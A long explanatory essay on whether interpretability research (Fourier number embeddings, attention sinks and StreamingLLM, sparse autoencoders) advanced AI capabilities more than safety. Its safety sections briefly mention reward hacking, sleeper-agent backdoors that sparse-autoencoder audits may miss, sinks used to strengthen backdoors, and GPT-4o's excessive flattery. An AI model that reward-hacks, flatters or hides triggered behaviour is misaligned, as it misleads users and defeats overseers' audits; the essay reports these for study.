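At *T* = 10, the number 18 lies 0.8 of the way round the circle. Adding 5 moves it half a turn, to 0.3, which gives the last digit of 23. At *T* = 100, adding 5 moves it from 0.18 to 0.23, which gives both digits.

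With the embeddings from *FoNE*, a model with about 38 million parameters needed only 6,400 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition. With conventional embeddings it needed 409,600, 64 times as many. A later version of *FoNE* reports that a model of this size trained from scratch also beat a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters at addition, subtraction and multiplication. These gains are large but limited to arithmetic exercises. The 2025 paper left adding the method to pretrained language models for future research.

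Frontier models had not obviously adopted anything similar by late 2025. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and criticised the usual practice of splitting a number into several tokens. The models added almost perfectly but struggled with multiplication and division unless they wrote out long chains of reasoning, and a single calculation could take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens.

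Wave embeddings are less useful for those operations. A network can add two numbers by combining the matching waves one pair at a time, but to multiply them it needs information from many waves at once. *FoNE* managed three-digit multiplication perfectly, but Kreitner and colleagues wanted to handle up to 15 significant digits and proposed an encoding based on binary digits instead. Models can also pass a calculation to a calculator or a program, so better addition was not a bottleneck for the leading companies.

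The idea of feeding waves into a network is also older than the grokking paper. The original transformer marked each token's position with sines and cosines, and computer vision researchers were using Fourier features for coordinates by 2020. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) encodes prices as waves for a product recommendation system, and credits that vision research. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) uses an encoder closer to *FoNE*, with periods that are powers of ten. Somebody could easily have thought of wave embeddings for numbers without interpretability research, although knowing that language models already use such waves made the idea more attractive.

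### Attempts to speed up grokking

Hobbhahn had expected any benefit to come from faster learning, and several groups have tried to shorten the delay before a network groks. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, started from the gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter at each training step. They guessed that its rapid fluctuations lead to memorising and its slow drift to generalising. Their method keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and adds a multiple of it back:

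*m* ← α*m* + (1 − α)*g*

new gradient = *g* + λ*m*

A network learning multiplication modulo 97 normally needed 39,890 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples. An early version of the method, which averaged the last 100 gradients, cut this to 2,940. Adding weight decay made learning about 50 times faster than normal when measured in steps, but about 20 times faster in real time because each step took longer. The method also helped with handwritten digits and film reviews, but only in networks set up to grok. In the film-review test, for instance, the network started with unusually large parameters. These results do not show that the method would speed up ordinary training, because researchers had created the delay on purpose.

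Other methods followed. *NeuralGrok* (2025) trains a small extra network to adjust the gradients, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) and *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) propose further changes to training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) induces grokking by temporarily raising the effective learning rate, roughly the size of each update relative to the parameters. It also applies this technique to a more practical problem, training networks that have to keep learning as their data change.

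Efforts to train models faster have also influenced grokking research. Muon's developers created it, a method for updating parameters, to train a small GPT-2 model faster, and they did so without help from grokking research. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) later tried it on grokking and found, in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, that it reduced the average time to grok by about a third.

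The later studies owe different amounts to the toy-model paper:

| Study | Use of the toy-model paper | Largest model examined |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2024) | Earlier research with a matching pattern | GPT-J inside; GPT-4 by its answers only |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Stated inspiration for the proposed algorithm | Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Convergent Evolution* | Earlier research, partly criticised | DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters |
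| *FoNE* | Background; the stated inspiration is the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues | About a billion parameters |
| *Grokfast* | Background; the method comes from signal processing | Small networks |
| Tveit and colleagues | Background | A small transformer |

The studies that extended to large models only examined them. Neither *FoNE* nor *Grokfast* has a demonstrated use in frontier models. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025, but Muon did not come from research on grokking.

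### What safety research gained

Nanda and colleagues wanted to understand abilities that appear suddenly, because some of them are dangerous. One of their examples was reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. If researchers could measure hidden progress towards such behaviour, they might get a warning before it appeared.

The paper showed that hidden progress can exist, but it did not provide a usable warning. The team had to analyse the finished network before they could choose which waves to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come. A warning system for a frontier model would have to work before anyone knew what the model was about to learn.

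Modular addition became a good test case for interpretability researchers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls it a canonical problem for studying how networks learn. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the analysis to ask whether different networks learn the same algorithm. This matters for safety because an explanation of one model is much more useful if it also applies to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task, and that they nicknamed the two algorithms the Clock and the Pizza. If even modular addition has more than one solution, researchers should be careful about assuming that two large models reason alike.

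These benefits fall in the lower half of Nanda's estimated range, which was minor to moderate. They improved how researchers study networks but did not give researchers a way to make a deployed model safer.

### How the two predictions turned out

Nanda's forecast has been more accurate. The clearest contribution to capabilities, *FoNE*, came by the kind of indirect route he described. A study of a toy network helped prompt studies of language models, and one of those led to a new embedding. The gains so far are in small models doing arithmetic.

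Hobbhahn was right that other researchers would try to make grokking faster, but *Grokfast* did not derive its method from Nanda's algorithm, and Muon came from ordinary engineering. He claimed only "some chance" of an effect in the long run, so the absence of a large effect after four years does not prove him wrong. He was also right that the details of one phenomenon could interest people who build models, but the most important detail was how the network represents numbers, not why it generalises late.

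Nanda's forecast held up better than his reason for not worrying. He had called the work very specific to toy models, but researchers later found related representations in models millions of times larger. Asking whether the work was specific to toy models was a good guide to how soon anyone could use the result, but not to where similar structures would appear. The result stayed harmless mainly because the leading companies had little need for better addition. If rotation had been an efficient way to do something those companies found difficult, the small size of Nanda's network would have done little to prevent harm.

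## Attention sinks and the handling of long texts

In 2023, companies wanted chatbots that could hold long conversations cheaply, but had little use for better addition. A language model stores information about every earlier token, so it needs more memory as the conversation grows. Models at the time also failed on texts much longer than those they had trained on. A finding about attention heads led to a simple fix.

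### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

An attention head converts its scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight(*i*) = exp(*x*(*i*)) / [exp(*x*(1)) + exp(*x*(2)) + … + exp(*x*(*n*))]

Here *x*(*i*) is the score of the token at position *i*. The weights add up to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. This is awkward when a head has nothing to retrieve. An induction head, for instance, has nothing to copy if the current token has not appeared before.

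Suppose that such a head reads "Ada Lovelace met" and gives the three tokens scores of −2, −3 and −4, all low because none of them is relevant. Softmax still gives "Ada" about two thirds of the weight. Lowering every score by 5 makes no difference, because only the gaps between scores matter. The result changes if the denominator contains an extra 1:

| Scores | Ordinary weights | Weights with 1 added to the denominator | Total of the new weights |
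|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −4 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.17 |
| −7, −8, −9 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.0009, 0.0003, 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The extra term lets a head give every token a low score and pass on almost nothing. Evan Miller proposed this change in a 2023 blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*. He called ordinary attention a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed".

Ordinary transformers lack the extra term and learn a workaround during training. Many heads give a very high score to one uninformative token, usually the first in the text. They copy almost nothing from it, or copy the same thing whatever the text. If "Ada" scores 5 and the other two tokens score 0, "Ada" gets 98.7 per cent of the weight and the others get 0.7 per cent each. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks.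 In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, except in the bottom two layers. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (2025) describes later research on what causes sinks. Xiangming Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with functions whose weights don't have to add up to one, and sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters, which strongly supports the softmax explanation. Federico Barbero and colleagues found that sinks may also be useful, because they keep deep models from mixing information between tokens so much that the differences between tokens disappear. In Llama 3.1 405B, 80 per cent of the attention heads had sinks.

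### StreamingLLM

To avoid repeating calculations, a language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. (A value is the information that a head brings across from a token.) The obvious way to limit the size of this cache is a sliding window, which drops the oldest token whenever a new one arrives. Xiao and colleagues found that models failed as soon as the first few tokens left the window. They tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache:

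| Contents of the cache | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the real opening, so the model needed some tokens in the first positions, but it mattered little which ones. The invented scores above show why losing a sink is so damaging. If "Ada" drops out, the other two tokens go from 0.7 per cent of the weight to 50 per cent each, and the head passes on a lot of irrelevant information.

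The repair, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens and slides the window over the rest. It numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of their position in the text. With it, and without further training, models from four families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, kept a stable perplexity over texts of 4 million tokens. The only other method that worked recalculated the whole window for every new token, and StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token.

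StreamingLLM does not give a model a longer memory. In one test, a model with about 2,000 tokens in its cache had to answer questions about earlier lines of a text. It answered 75 per cent correctly when the answer lay 1,840 tokens back and none when it lay 2,300 tokens back. The method suits a long chat in which only the recent part matters, but not questions about a long document.

Xiao and colleagues also trained three small models to see whether a better design would make the repair unnecessary. The ordinary model needed several early tokens in its cache. The second model used Miller's extra 1, which helped only partly because the model still relied on early tokens. The third model was trained with a special sink token at the start of every text and needed only that one. Xiao and colleagues recommended that developers train future models this way.

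### Related discoveries in 2023 and 2024

Other groups were working on similar problems, so attention sinks are a good test of whether someone else would soon have found the same result. Part of the finding dated from 2019, when two groups studying BERT, an early Google language model, noticed that its attention heads often attended to full stops and to the marker that separates sentences. They suggested that a head did this when its function did not apply.

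In June 2023, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort built on those studies in *Quantizable Transformers*. They worked at the chip company Qualcomm and wanted to make quantisation easier. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, but a few very large activations make it inaccurate. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If these have to cover −1,500 to 2,600, they are about 16 apart, and an activation of 0.2 rounds to zero.

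They traced the large activations to heads that were leaving a token unchanged. To give the other tokens almost no weight, such a head needs a very large gap between scores, and large activations in the previous layer produce the gap. Softmax never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. One of their remedies, clipped softmax, stretches the weights and cuts off the ends:

new weight = 1.03 × old weight − 0.03, or 0 if this is negative

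Any weight below about 0.029 then becomes exactly zero. Converting an ordinary BERT model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to 1,294, but with clipped softmax it rose only from 4.41 to 4.55. The other remedy was a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output and can switch it off.

Bondarenko and colleagues saw the same pattern in a vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The large activations and most of the attention fell on uninformative patches, such as background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found the same phenomenon while investigating why DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, worked badly with a method for finding objects in images. About 2 per cent of its patch tokens had roughly ten times the usual magnitude. Adding spare tokens, called registers, removed these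 outliers from the image patches and raised the object-finding score on one standard test from 35.3 to 55.4.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* appeared on 28 September 2023, one day before the StreamingLLM paper. Both papers came partly from Meta, where Guangxuan Xiao had been an intern that summer. Chi Han and colleagues proposed a version of StreamingLLM's repair, with a similar attention pattern and renumbered positions, in a paper that Xiao and colleagues describe as concurrent.

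In February 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues connected these findings in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were enormous, with the largest about 2,600 and the median 0.2. These massive activations attracted attention to their tokens. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference, so they worked as constants regardless of the input. Small GPT-2 models did not develop them when each attention head had its own extra key and value.

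Sun and colleagues also questioned the original account of registers. Darcet and colleagues had found that the outlier tokens carried information about the whole image. On one aircraft-recognition task, a simple classifier scored 79.1 per cent from an outlier token and 17.1 per cent from an ordinary one. But when Sun and colleagues replaced all the register activations with fixed averages, accuracy on a standard image classification test hardly changed. Both results can be correct, because a token may carry information that a model does not need for a given task.

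| Date | Group | Starting problem | Known links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Bondarenko and colleagues | Quantisation | Cited the BERT studies of 2019 |
| 2023, before the StreamingLLM paper | Miller | Outliers that hinder quantisation | Xiao and colleagues say that findings about outliers led to the proposal |
| 28 September 2023 | Darcet and colleagues | Poor object-finding in a vision model | Cited none of the others |
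| 29 September 2023 | Xiao and colleagues | Long conversations | Cited Bondarenko and Miller, and described Darcet's research as parallel |
| February 2024 | Sun and colleagues | Unexplained large activations | Cited all four and thanked Darcet for discussions |

Only Darcet and colleagues seem to have made the discovery without using the others' work, though we can't rule out conversations within Meta from citations alone. But if Xiao and colleagues had kept their paper private, engineers would still have had an explanation of the problem, two remedies from Qualcomm, Miller's formula and Han's similar repair. Withholding the paper would probably have delayed the engineering benefits by months at most.

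The BERT studies reported in 2019 that attention heads put their attention on uninformative tokens. This observation became much more valuable four years later, when companies were running large models in long conversations and trying to compress them. An author may be right that capabilities teams do not need a result at the time of publication, but they may need it a few years later.

### Adoption

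Software companies adopted StreamingLLM quickly. Intel added it to a software package in October 2023, the popular Hugging Face library added attention sinks in December, and NVIDIA followed in January 2024. These packages run existing models, so using the method did not require training a new one.

Changes to the models themselves took longer. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a learned sink term in every head:

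weight(*i*) = exp(*x*(*i*)) / [exp(*s*) + exp(*x*(1)) + … + exp(*x*(*n*))]

Training sets *s* separately for each head. If *s* is 0, exp(*s*) is 1 and the formula is Miller's. According to MIT HAN Lab, OpenAI credited the design to StreamingLLM, although Xiao's version used a whole token instead of one number. The lab speculates that the sink term also helped OpenAI store the models' parameters in 4 bits each. OpenAI trusted the design enough to use it in a large training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of the larger model at 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips.

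Alibaba's Qwen team chose a gate, as Bondarenko and colleagues had in 2023. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink when a gate followed the attention calculation. The gate also improved performance, so removing the sink was only one reason to adopt it. The paper attributes the improvement to the gate making the calculation more flexible and switching off much of the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. It argues that sinks, including the kind in gpt-oss, make the heads in a layer work like a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of a network contribute to each token.

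Research on vision models has developed similarly. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that gives every image in a sequence its own registers and uses them to exchange information between images. Earlier models usually discarded the registers at the end, but this one keeps them for later tasks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to repair existing models without retraining them, by identifying the neurons that create the outlier tokens and editing their activations.

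Other researchers are trying to make models smaller. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether engineers can remove the heads that mostly attend to a sink while keeping the first token, which the whole model may depend on. Sinks matter less in diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a whole text over several steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that sinks in these models move during this process and that hiding the main ones does little harm.

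Engineers applied all these methods without a complete explanation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that it was still poorly understood how a token develops massive activations. They traced them to a single number in the input to one MLP layer. When this number passes a threshold, the layer outputs massive activations.

### What engineers and safety researchers gained

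Engineers gained more accurate compression, better vision models, a component used in at least two families of released language models, and a way to run long conversations with fewer computing resources. Safety researchers gained much less, and most of what they gained came later.

One benefit was to interpretability itself. Researchers often use attention maps to see which parts of an input a model is using, and a sink dominates the map without providing any information about the input. Registers made the maps of vision models much clearer. Sun and colleagues suggested that their extra keys and values could do the same for language models, but tested them only in a small GPT-2 model.

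Attention sinks also have some direct uses. *Surgery* (2026) uses them to defend a model against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains away its safeguards. It also notes that other researchers have used sinks to make backdoors (also called trojans) more effective. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that use sinks to make image-and-text models less likely to describe things that aren't in the picture. This makes products more reliable, but it is not closely related to detecting a deceptive model.

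Xiao and colleagues could have foreseen much of this imbalance in September 2023. Capabilities teams clearly needed the result, since the work had started from a practical problem in running chatbots. Other groups were close behind or already ahead. The experiments used released models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the explanation applied to any transformer with ordinary softmax. Xiao and colleagues listed efficiency and wider access among the benefits of their work, and misinformation and bias among its risks, but claimed no benefit for alignment.

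Three of the four questions therefore gave reasons for caution, and only the likelihood of independent discovery favoured publication. Nanda's rule would also have favoured publication, because the paper added to the understanding of models. Publication was probably reasonable, mainly because much of the result was already public. The decision would have been much harder for a group that had found the sinks, the explanation and the repair years before anyone else.

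### Whether this was interpretability

In August 2025 Potts used this research to answer the field's sceptics, arguing that sustained study of attention, including outlier values and attention sinks, had led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Potts also gave registers as an example. Much of this study was informal, like the research on encoding word order, but Potts still counted it as interpretability. In Potts's view, sceptics who accept the analysis but say the resulting improvement lies outside the field define the field too narrowly.

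The opposing view is that this was ordinary engineering diagnosis. Xiao calls the origin of StreamingLLM "a practical engineering problem". A system failed, and an engineer plotted what was happening inside it and saw a way to repair it. Programmers do this every day without claiming to practise a separate science. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to compress models, and Darcet and colleagues wanted a vision model to work with an existing method. None of them set out to recover the algorithm that a network runs, and the success of their repairs is little evidence about whether that more ambitious project will produce improvements.

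The methods do not cleanly separate this work from mechanistic interpretability. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first tokens with line breaks to decide between two explanations. Sun and colleagues set activations to zero and measured the damage, much as Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces a fault to particular neurons, which would count as interpretability under almost any definition. The stronger argument for a distinction is that these researchers stopped when they understood enough to fix something, whereas mechanistic interpretability aims at a fuller explanation.

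The definition matters because it changes the field's record on capability externalities:

| What counts | Place of the attention-sink research | Record on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Any research that explains behaviour by examining a network's internal workings | Included | Interpretability has already changed widely used models and software |
| Only the search for the algorithms that networks run | Mostly excluded | The record rests on less direct cases, such as the influence of induction heads on H3 and its successors |
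| Only interpretability research done for the sake of safety | Excluded, because its authors intended to help engineers | These improvements are not externalities at all |

The first definition fits the usual meaning of interpretability best, and on that definition Potts is right that the field has improved models. But anyone who counts gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next among its achievements also has to count them when asking whether interpretability makes AI more powerful. People who use the narrow definition to argue that the field has been harmless can't cite those models as evidence that it is useful. Potts is consistent on this point, since improving models is one of Potts's goals for the field. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not yet produced a comparable success for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and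 fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of its internal workings played a part.

The third definition is the least helpful to an author with a new result, because engineers can use a finding whatever its author intended. The choice between the other two affects which past cases are comparable. Someone who has found the cause of a fault in a widely used type of model should expect engineers to respond as they did to attention sinks, within weeks if the fix needs no retraining. For someone who has explained one more algorithm in a small network, the record of narrow mechanistic research is a better guide.

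## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In 2023 several people predicted that mechanistic research on superposition would turn out to be risky. Superposition is the way a network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons. (A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number.) They predicted this before the main method for studying superposition had shown what it could do, so we can check their predictions against later events.

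### Storing more features than there are neurons

Interpreting a network would be much easier if each neuron stood for one concept. Many neurons instead seem to respond to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron was active for the face of a cat and for the front of a car. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks to show how this could happen. Each network receives a list *x* of invented concepts, or features, squeezes it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to recover the original:

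*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and *b* to reduce the squared error, weighting errors on important features more heavily.

One of these networks had five features and room for only two numbers. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important and ignored the rest, but when they were rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap.

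The simplest case is two features that share one number. Suppose W gives them weights of 1 and −1, and *b* is zero:

| Features | Stored number | Before ReLU | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
| 0, 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, 0 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are active. If each is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 400 inputs. The network can therefore store nearly twice as many features while making few mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs like this in their trained networks.

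Language has an enormous number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people who are only modestly well known, and who presumably come up much less than once in a million tokens. They suggest that superposition may in effect make models much bigger.

*Toy Models of Superposition* was motivated mainly by safety. It defines a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets researchers list every feature in a model. With a complete list, researchers might be able to show that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. They could get the list by training models without superposition, by finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or by combining the two.

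### The predictions of 2023

The same knowledge might help engineers build models that use less computation. Elhage and colleagues noted that models are limited by computation, not by the number of neurons. If a model used computation only for active neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would probably work better than superposition. The mixture-of-experts design partly does this by using only a few blocks of neurons for each token. Engineers had already studied that design thoroughly, and Elhage and colleagues did not think their theory changed the case for using it to improve capabilities.

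In a footnote, Hobbhahn and Chan qualified their warning about a tenfold cut in computation. They thought a sparse coding scheme, which describes activations as combinations of a few features, was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that let researchers decode features everywhere in the network.

Nanda called superposition one of the biggest open problems in mechanistic interpretability and thought that understanding it better was well worth the capability externalities. A commenter under Wache's post about H3 mostly expected a solution to do more harm than good, but also expected large short-term benefits for alignment and thought the balance would be better if AGI was close. Charbel-Raphaël predicted more broadly in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that interpretability would be too hazardous to publish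 once it became useful.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for the feature directions in a model that has already been trained. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

encoder: *c* = ReLU(M*x* + *b*)

decoder: *x̂* = Mᵀ*c*

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + …)

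Here *x* holds the language model's activations at one token. The encoder turns them into a longer list, *c*, with one coefficient for each feature, and the decoder approximates the activations from that list. Each row of M is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

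Suppose that a model's activations consist of two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let *b* be zero and α be 0.1. For the activations (2, 0), the encoder calculates 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 2 and gets (2, 0), which is exactly right. However, the three directions add up to zero, so raising every coefficient by 1 would give the same reconstruction. The penalty on coefficients decides between the two descriptions:

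| Coefficients | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The method can also go wrong in this small space. If the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives each feature only 0.5 because their directions partly cancel. Real models have more dimensions. The two that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, have 512 and 1,024 at each position.

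To test whether the features made sense, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each one from examples and then predict from the description where else it would be active. SAE features scored better on average than neurons and other alternatives, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Individual scores were modest; in one layer, the first five features scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. One feature was active only on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition.

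Their paper appeared in September 2023. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied a similar method to a one-layer language model. In May 2024, Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

### The four questions in autumn 2023

Capabilities teams had no obvious need for an SAE. They wanted cheaper and stronger models, and an SAE leaves the original model unchanged while adding another network to train and run.

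Two groups published within about a month of each other, so independent discovery was almost certain and keeping either paper private would have achieved very little. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had already publicly described the task as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, and researchers had studied such problems since the 1990s.

The models were small, but anyone can train an SAE on any layer of any transformer, and an author following the lesson of induction heads would have treated that generality as a reason for caution. The case for publication was still strong, since a list of features seemed most useful to people looking for dangerous ones, and even Hobbhahn and Chan thought sparse coding was the less worrying kind of progress.

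### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs worked better than some critics had expected. Charbel-Raphaël, who knew people who had tried the idea without success, later admitted to being surprised. But it was harder to show that SAEs outperformed existing tools at anything useful.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. In detection, a method has to recognise passages that contain a concept. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In steering, it has to make the model bring a concept into its answers, usually by adding a direction to the activations. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

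| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

SAEs performed much worse even though the concepts came from the descriptions of SAE features. Wu and colleagues partly blamed those descriptions, which were written by a program and tended to focus on single words. The detection results support this, because choosing features with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, though that is still about the same as the score from counting words.

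*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal. With a better way of choosing and labelling features, SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. But the procedure uses labelled data, so it gives up part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

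Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that results depend heavily on the baseline. Some classifiers built on SAE features had a large lead over a weak baseline but a much smaller one over a stronger baseline. The review recommends ordinary supervised detectors when researchers already know what they want to detect. It considers SAEs more promising for exploration, when researchers have many questions about the same model.

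Auditors also need to explore, because they may not know what a model is hiding. Some studies in the review tried to diagnose what an update changed inside a model or to locate backdoors. SAEs are also used outside safety auditing. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists an October 2025 project that deployed SAE-based detectors of personal data at the Japanese company Rakuten.

An audit based on SAEs can still miss the most important behaviour. Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. An SAE trained only on texts without the trigger would probably contain no feature for the hidden behaviour. Finding a feature for lies also doesn't prove that a model lies, because an honest model also needs such a feature to recognise lies in its input.

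### An efficiency gain

The clearest documented capability gain came from Meta. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, used SAE features to train new language models, in a method called CoCoMix:

1. A small existing model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, reads the training text, and an SAE extracts the features at each token.
2. The method selects the features with the most influence on GPT-2's prediction of the correct next token.
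3. The new model learns to predict these features as well as the next token.
4. It compresses its predicted features into one extra set of activations and inserts this after each token's own activations.

A model with 1.38 billion parameters matched the results of ordinary training while using 21.5 per cent fewer tokens. The features came from a model about a tenth of its size, so the larger model was not just copying a stronger one.

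CoCoMix reduces the amount of training text needed, but not necessarily the computation. The layers after the insertion process two positions for every token. Training on 78.5 per cent of the tokens therefore takes less computation overall only if each token takes less than 1.27 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.785). Tack and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more computation than standard training, and they do not claim an overall saving. Even if the method added no computation per token, the saving would be a factor of 1.27, far below the factor of ten that Hobbhahn and Chan mentioned.

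The gain came directly from published interpretability research. Tack and colleagues cited both papers from autumn 2023 as inspiration and used an SAE for GPT-2 that other researchers had released. Releasing a trained SAE helped engineers more than describing the method alone would have, because they could start experimenting at once.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also list studies that use SAEs to select training data and build search systems. None of these uses is a new way to build much more efficient transformers.

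### The return to individual neurons

By 2026 some researchers doubted that they needed SAEs at all. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the original example, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. It turned out that no later part of the network used that combination, and Cammarata knew of no other published circuit of the right kind.

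The image model, InceptionV1, had also been unusually hard to interpret, with almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons became easy to interpret. The model was no larger and had no extra training data. Here capabilities research unintentionally helped interpretability, the reverse of what people had feared in 2023.

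Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that appeared to have mixed jobs had developed them in small steps during training. For example, one first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations researchers include.

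Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

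Neurons may also be useful for safety. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons were worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples usually are, but they need no training or labels of their own.

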